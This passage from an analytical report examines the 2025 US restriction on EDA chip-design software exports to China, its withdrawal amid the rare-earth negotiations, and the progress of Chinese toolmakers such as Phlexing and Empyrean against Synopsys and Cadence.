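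Synopsys received its letter on 29 May and suspended its financial forecasts for the quarter and the full year that day. Its shares fell more than 10 percent over two days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Synopsys Suspends Guidance After US Notice on Export Curbs* (2025). Siemens EDA confirmed that BIS had also contacted it. A source at a Chinese chip design company told Caixin that by 29 May Cadence's software and Siemens's Calibre were no longer available for download, while Synopsys's software still was. This is one person's account, but it fits the dates of the letters.

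In 2025, BIS restricted EDA software through "is informed" letters, an unusual legal instrument. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) explains that these letters normally tell a company that it needs a licence to supply particular organisations or destinations. In the EDA letters, BIS treated all of China as a diversion risk. It had already used an "is informed" letter in April 2025 to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip. A letter takes effect without a published rule or comment period, and BIS can withdraw it just as quickly. It binds only the company that receives it, so other American toolmakers could continue to sell.

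Installed software kept working, but the vendors stopped providing updates and other services. On 2 July BIS withdrew the requirement, and Synopsys and Cadence began to restore access. The restriction had lasted 40 days for Cadence and 34 for Synopsys.

The 34-day cutoff was probably too short to stop many projects. If software licences run for three years and renewals are spread evenly, only about 3 percent would expire in 34 days, while a third would expire within a year. The cutoff therefore showed that the United States could block access to the software, but it didn't test how Chinese designers would cope once their licences ran out.

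### Was it a bargaining counter?

Kirkland & Ellis wrote in June 2025 that the letters fitted a wider use of export controls as leverage in the rare-earth negotiations, and that the American government might withdraw them if relations improved. The timing supports this reading. On 4 April China began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements, some of which are essential for high-performance magnets. The two governments announced a truce in Geneva on 12 May, but American officials soon complained that China was approving exports too slowly. Cadence's letter came 11 days after the truce.

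The best evidence comes from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who spoke to reporters after further talks in London on 9 and 10 June. He said the United States had imposed measures while the rare earths were not arriving, and would lift them as China approved exports. He was speaking about American measures in general, but BIS withdrew the EDA letters three weeks later.

The NUDT case shows that the military concern was real, but it does not explain why BIS withdrew the requirement. BIS gave no sign that the risk had fallen in 40 days, and less than four weeks after lifting the requirement it penalised Cadence for supplying NUDT, a military university. Some officials may have wanted the control for its own sake, but the government as a whole used it to bargain.

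China also had leverage because Synopsys could not complete its purchase of Ansys without approval from China's market regulator. The regulator approved the deal, with conditions, on 14 July, 12 days after BIS withdrew the letters. The timing suggests an exchange, but the review might have ended that month anyway. The review also gave China much less leverage than rare earths did, because blocking the merger would have hurt two companies, while a shortage of magnets threatened car factories and weapons makers.

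### After the withdrawal

The withdrawal left the Entity List, the GAAFET rule and the December 2024 provisions in place. On 9 October 2025 China announced much wider rare-earth controls, and the next day President Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff and export controls on "any and all critical software" from 1 November. He did not define the term, though EDA was an obvious candidate. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed on a new truce, under which China suspended its October controls for a year. The United States did not impose the software controls on 1 November.

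The next major BIS rule on chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS's summary describes new restrictions on data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies, licence requirements for AI chips going to five more countries, and stricter checks at foundries. It mentions no change to the controls on design software.

The stricter foundry checks still affect users of that software. Foundries must presume that certain advanced logic chips are restricted data-centre chips unless the designer is on an approved or authorised list or the foundry can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule leaves foundries fewer ways to overcome this presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. A Chinese firm may therefore have a valid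 licence for every tool it needs but be unable to find a foreign foundry to make its chip.

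## How Huawei and Empyrean are replacing the American tools

Huawei lost access to new American EDA software when BIS put it on the Entity List in 2019. Reinsch and Junusova report that Huawei and its design subsidiary HiSilicon had already bought many ten-year licences for tools that work down to 7 nm. If they bought them shortly before the ban, the licences will expire around 2028 or 2029. Huawei also tried and failed to arrange joint development with the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics, which would have let it share EDA licences.

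Chinese firms could also copy newer versions of the American tools. Reinsch and Junusova consider this hard below 28 nm, because foundries revise their process design kits (PDKs) about once a month and an outdated or pirated kit causes errors that a foundry would notice. This deters Huawei less, because its foundry, SMIC, is also on the Entity List and has no obvious reason to report a customer.

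In March 2023 Huawei announced that it and Chinese toolmakers had developed EDA tools for chips at 14 nm and above. SMIC was already using a 7 nm process, which is outside that range, to make the Kirin processors that returned to Huawei phones that August. Huawei has since shipped over 100 million products with Kirin chips, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown indicating that SMIC made a recent Kirin chip on a denser process that is still in the 7 nm class.

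Huawei can design 7 nm chips for volume production without new licences from the three vendors. But a teardown cannot show which software the designers used, and they could have relied entirely on American tools that Huawei had already licensed.

### The tool chain of November 2026

The best evidence that Huawei is moving to Chinese tools comes from a forum it held in Beijing on 24 November 2026, where He Qing, chairman of the Hangzhou toolmaker Phlexing, presented "Tau EDA", a set of tools Phlexing had developed with Huawei. Huawei had then linked Phlexing's software with tools from other Chinese vendors and tested the chain on an actual chip project, according to TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026).

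Phlexing's two main products are both signoff tools. GloryEX calculates the resistance and capacitance of a chip's wires from their shapes in the layout. Timing analysis needs these values because a signal takes longer to charge a wire with more of either. A wire with a resistance of 1,000 ohms and a capacitance of 50 femtofarads has a time constant (resistance times capacitance) of 50 picoseconds, a quarter of the clock cycle of a 5 GHz chip. If an extraction tool like GloryEX underestimates these values, a chip can pass timing analysis and still fail after it is manufactured.

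GloryBolt checks the wires that deliver power. Voltage drops along them, and a gate that receives too little voltage switches late or not at all. Kundojjala and colleagues name StarRC and RedHawk, which Synopsys now owns, as the standard tools for these two jobs.

Linking tools from several vendors is hard because each program has to read the files that another writes, and their estimates have to agree. If the extraction tool calculates a longer delay for a wire than the routing tool estimated, engineers have to route the wire again. The test shows that a group of Chinese tools can exchange data on a real design. Chip designers, several foundries and packaging companies took part, according to 网易's report *华为与行芯科技打造“韬EDA”，实现行业首次国产EDA工具串链成功* (2026).

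It does not establish that a foundry made the chip or that the chip worked. He's presentation, as reported, did not give the process node, yield or chip speed, or say which design steps the chain covers, who made the other tools or whether any foreign software remained in the flow. Phlexing's own products cover only two checks near the end. The description could apply to a chain that runs from code to tapeout or to one that starts after place and route.

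He called this the industry's first successful chain of Chinese EDA tools. If he is right, the tools Huawei announced in 2023 probably either were separate programs or worked only alongside foreign ones.

Huawei's cooperation with Phlexing, which began in 2019, may matter more than the test. In 2024 the two companies began developing a joint PDK for designs that combine several manufacturing processes, according to 凤凰网's *国产芯片设计软件不再“各干各的”？* (2026). Foundries normally do this kind of work with the three vendors, which is one reason newcomers fall behind. The joint projects added 27 product features in 2025 and 37 in 2026, with 30 more planned for 2027. These counts don't measure quality, but they do show that Phlexing has a customer that keeps asking for changes.

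### Why Huawei's stacked chips need new tools

Huawei named the tools after its "Tau Scaling Law", a May 2026 proposal for improving chips without shrinking transistors, by reducing the time signals spend travelling. Huawei's method, LogicFolding, splits a flat circuit into layers and stacks them, which shortens the wires. A wire that is 30 percent shorter has about 30 percent less resistance and capacitance, so its time constant falls by about half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The gain on a real chip is smaller, because designers already break up long wires with extra gates that boost the signal.

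This plan makes Huawei's old licences less useful, because its American tools date from 2019 or earlier and were not built for LogicFolding. A tool for stacked logic has to assign each gate to a layer, extract the vertical connections as well as the horizontal ones, and check power and heat across the whole stack. Huawei also cannot buy newer American software for this.

Huang Yu, Huawei's chief scientist for EDA, said at a trade fair in 2026 that design tools were the biggest challenge for the Tau approach, according to 中华网's *华为携手行芯推出“韬EDA” 推动国产芯片设计工具发展* (2026). An analyst in TechInsights' *The Chip Insider® Huawei Advanced packaging Moore’s Law* calls the progress of Chinese EDA companies the biggest unknown in Huawei's plan.

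Huawei's second Tau paper reports that its 2026 and 2027 Kirin chips have both taped out, according to TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*. Tools good enough to finish such designs must therefore exist, but it is unclear whether they are Phlexing's, Huawei's own or modified American ones.

Peking University has also built a prototype design tool for Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture. The tool reduced total wire length by 30 percent compared with conventional tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Peking University builds 3D chip design tool tailored to Huawei's LogicFolding architecture*. The researchers tested it on open-source circuits, which are usually much smaller and simpler than a phone processor.

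Chip stacking could help Chinese toolmakers because the three vendors have a smaller lead in it than in flat chips. But each layer is a chip with its own gates, wires and design rules, so a vendor that is weak at ordinary place and route will be weak at place and route for stacked chips too.

### Empyrean's sales and acquisitions

Huawei has to use whatever tools it can get, but most of Empyrean's potential customers can still buy from Synopsys or Cadence, so Empyrean's sales are a better test of whether Chinese tools can compete. Empyrean is China's largest EDA supplier, and the state has supported it since the 1990s. Its revenue in 2024 was about CNY 1.2 billion, or $170 million. Synopsys's revenue that year was about 36 times as large, Cadence's about 27 times, and Siemens EDA's probably more than ten times.

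Reinsch and Junusova put Empyrean's 2024 share of the Chinese market at 6 percent. That would make the market worth about $2.8 billion, slightly above the $2.0–2.7 billion implied by the three vendors' estimated sales in China.

The gap in research spending is similar. Synopsys spent roughly $2.4 billion, about 34 percent of its revenue, on research and development in fiscal 2025. Reinsch and Junusova estimate that China's EDA companies together spend about $270 million a year and employ 4,500 of the world's 43,000 EDA specialists.

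Empyrean is still strongest in analog design and lacks a complete digital flow. It has compared fully replacing Synopsys and Cadence to "coming to carmakers and asking to build rockets". Even so, it set a goal of replacing foreign tools by 2025, which it missed, and another of offering a complete design ecosystem by 2030.

Empyrean is now trying to buy the tools it lacks. *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps* (Li, 2026) reports that it plans to acquire control of Easy-Logic for about CNY 219 million ($32.9 million). Easy-Logic specialises in logic optimisation, a central part of synthesis that involves finding a smaller or faster circuit to compute the same function. Empyrean's other recent deals target verification and place and route, according to *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools* (Li, 2026).

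The three vendors also grew by acquisition, but on a much larger scale. Synopsys paid about a thousand times as much for Ansys as Empyrean plans to pay for Easy-Logic. The low price suggests that Easy-Logic has few customers so far. Empyrean will also have to make Easy-Logic's products work with the rest of the design flow.

Empyrean has itself been on the Entity List since December 2024. It responded by transferring control to the state-owned China Electronics Corporation, a change that may bring it more orders from state companies.

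Empyrean is also preparing for stacked chips. It recently introduced Argus, a physical verification platform for three-dimensional designs (Cao, 2026, *Can Huawei’s breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?*).

### Chinese tools at each design step

The table compares what Chinese vendors and researchers have announced with the evidence that customers use it.

| Step | Announced tool or plan | Node | Customer evidence | Source |
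|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification of the code | Empyrean is buying what it lacks | Not stated | None given | Li |
| Synthesis | Empyrean is buying Easy-Logic | Not stated | None given | Li |
| Place and route | Empyrean is buying what it lacks | Not stated | None given | Li |
| Place and route, stacked chips | Peking University prototype | Not stated | None; open-source test circuits only | Tom's Hardware |
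| Wire extraction | GloryEX (Phlexing) | Not stated | One Huawei project, described by Phlexing | TechNode |
| Power signoff | GloryBolt (Phlexing) | Not stated | Same project | TechNode |
| Physical verification, stacked chips | Argus (Empyrean) | Not stated | None given | Cao |
| Analog design | Empyrean's full flow for some chips | Not stated | Chinese analog tools have passed customer trials | Khan and colleagues; Randall |
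| Digital design, steps unspecified | Huawei's tools of 2023 | 14 nm and above | None given | Reinsch and Junusova |
| Parts of the flow | Empyrean | Down to 7 nm | None given | Reinsch and Junusova |

None of these sources names a Chinese tool for emulation or timing signoff, although Chinese companies may well sell some. Timing signoff matters more, because almost every designer now relies on Synopsys's PrimeTime for it.

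The nodes in the table all come from general statements by Huawei and Empyrean about what their tools support. No source gives a node for a particular tool. The customer evidence is also limited, and the most detailed example comes from a supplier speaking at its customer's event. A foundry's acceptance of a Chinese tool for signoff at 7 nm would be much stronger evidence, because the foundry would have to deal with the faulty chips if the tool were wrong.

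### What happened to American sales in China

Synopsys's revenue in China, excluding Ansys, fell 22 percent in fiscal 2025, according to Kundojjala and colleagues, and China went from 16 to 12 percent of its total sales. The Ansys purchase explains little of the drop in share, even though it increased Synopsys's total revenue. A 22 percent fall from $989.5 million leaves about $770 million, which is about 12 percent of Synopsys's revenue excluding Ansys.

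Synopsys told investors that companies it is barred from selling to were looking for alternatives, usually from Chinese EDA or IP suppliers. Kundojjala and colleagues add that Chinese vendors gained share at older nodes. But Synopsys's revenue in China fell by almost $220 million in one year, more than Empyrean's total revenue in 2024. Chinese vendors could have picked up most of that only by growing extremely fast, though they may have replaced some of it at much lower prices. The drop probably came partly from the cutoff of May to July 2025 and partly from Synopsys's semiconductor IP business, which was weak worldwide that year.

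Cadence faced the same cutoff and the same Chinese competitors as Synopsys, but its China business grew faster than it forecast in 2025. It expects China to provide 12–13 percent of its revenue in 2026, or about $710–780 million, compared with $550 million in 2024. If Chinese customers were abandoning American tools, Cadence's sales should have fallen too. Some customers may have moved from Synopsys to Cadence. Cadence also depends less on IP and is stronger in emulation hardware. Customers pay for that hardware mostly on delivery, so a few large orders can lift a year's sales.

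### Are export controls driving customers away?

Reinsch and Junusova argue in a CSIS paper that export controls lead Chinese companies to "design out" American suppliers by choosing tools and components that Washington cannot withhold. The American vendors then lose revenue that they would have spent on research, while their Chinese competitors gain customers and experience. The chipmaking equipment companies Applied Materials and Onto Innovation paid for the paper together with the EDA vendors' trade association. All three have an interest in looser controls, which is a reason to check the argument against other evidence. Synopsys's results support part of it.

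The paper's market figures give its argument weaker support. In them, Chinese vendors held 6.2 percent of their home market in 2018, 11.5 percent in 2020 and 12.5 percent in 2022. Most of the gain came around the time of Huawei's listing, and growth then slowed. The series ends too early to show the effect of the GAAFET rule or the 2025 cutoff. It also does not separate the effect of controls from that of Chinese subsidies, which began decades earlier.

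The damage to American research is also limited so far. If Synopsys cut research in proportion to the revenue it lost in China in fiscal 2025, it would spend about $75 million less, or 3 percent of its research budget. If it lost all its sales there, the same calculation gives a cut of about $290 million a year, which is more than all Chinese EDA companies combined spend on research but only an eighth of Synopsys's own budget. CSIS's summary of the paper ranks workforce shortages and weak enforcement above design-out as threats to the United States.

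Kundojjala and colleagues report that the leading tools' worldwide shares at 7 nm and below have been roughly stable for a decade, except in place and route. Experts cited in the CSIS paper doubt that China will have leading EDA tools within the next decade.

These accounts are compatible if Chinese vendors are winning customers at older nodes while the three vendors keep those at advanced nodes. They differ on what happens next. In CSIS's view, sales at older nodes fund the development of tools for newer ones. But a toolmaker also needs a foundry partner at each new node, and selling more 28 nm software does not provide one. Huawei and SMIC could fill that role at 7 nm, so the missing details of the November test are important.

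### Whether AI narrows the gap

Empyrean reports that AI agents cut one design task from four weeks to one, according to PurePC's *Chiński gigant EDA stawia na agentową AI* (2026). An advanced chip takes one to two years to design, so saving three weeks shortens the project by 3 to 6 percent, though the benefit would be much larger if agents did the same for many tasks. Another Chinese vendor, Xpeedic, released an agent platform and a process design kit (PDK) for stacked chips in October 2026, according to 界面's *芯和半导体发布EDA2027版本，AI for EDA走向平台化* (2026).

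The American vendors have been selling AI features for longer and have more results from customers. By early 2025, Cadence's customers had taped out more than 1,000 chips with its Cerebrus software, which searches automatically for better layouts. One customer, the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek, used it to reduce a chip's area by 5 percent and its power use by more than 6 percent. Such software runs the vendor's existing tools repeatedly, so it works best when those tools are already good.

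AI may help Chinese vendors more by writing their software. They have about a tenth of the world's EDA specialists, and coding agents make a shortage of programmers less serious. But agents cannot supply the measurements of finished chips that toolmakers need from foundries to check their extraction and timing models.

Under an agreement announced in September 2026, Synopsys and OpenAI are developing a model called GPT-Synopsys to automate the design flow. Synopsys's product chief, Ravi Subramanian, said the company is also exploring partnerships with Chinese AI labs to build similar tools for the Chinese market, in an interview relayed by IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026). The Chinese version would need an export licence wherever the underlying tools do, so it would not help Huawei. But Empyrean needs to win the Chinese companies that can still buy from Synopsys, and the new tools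 would give them a reason to stay with Synopsys.
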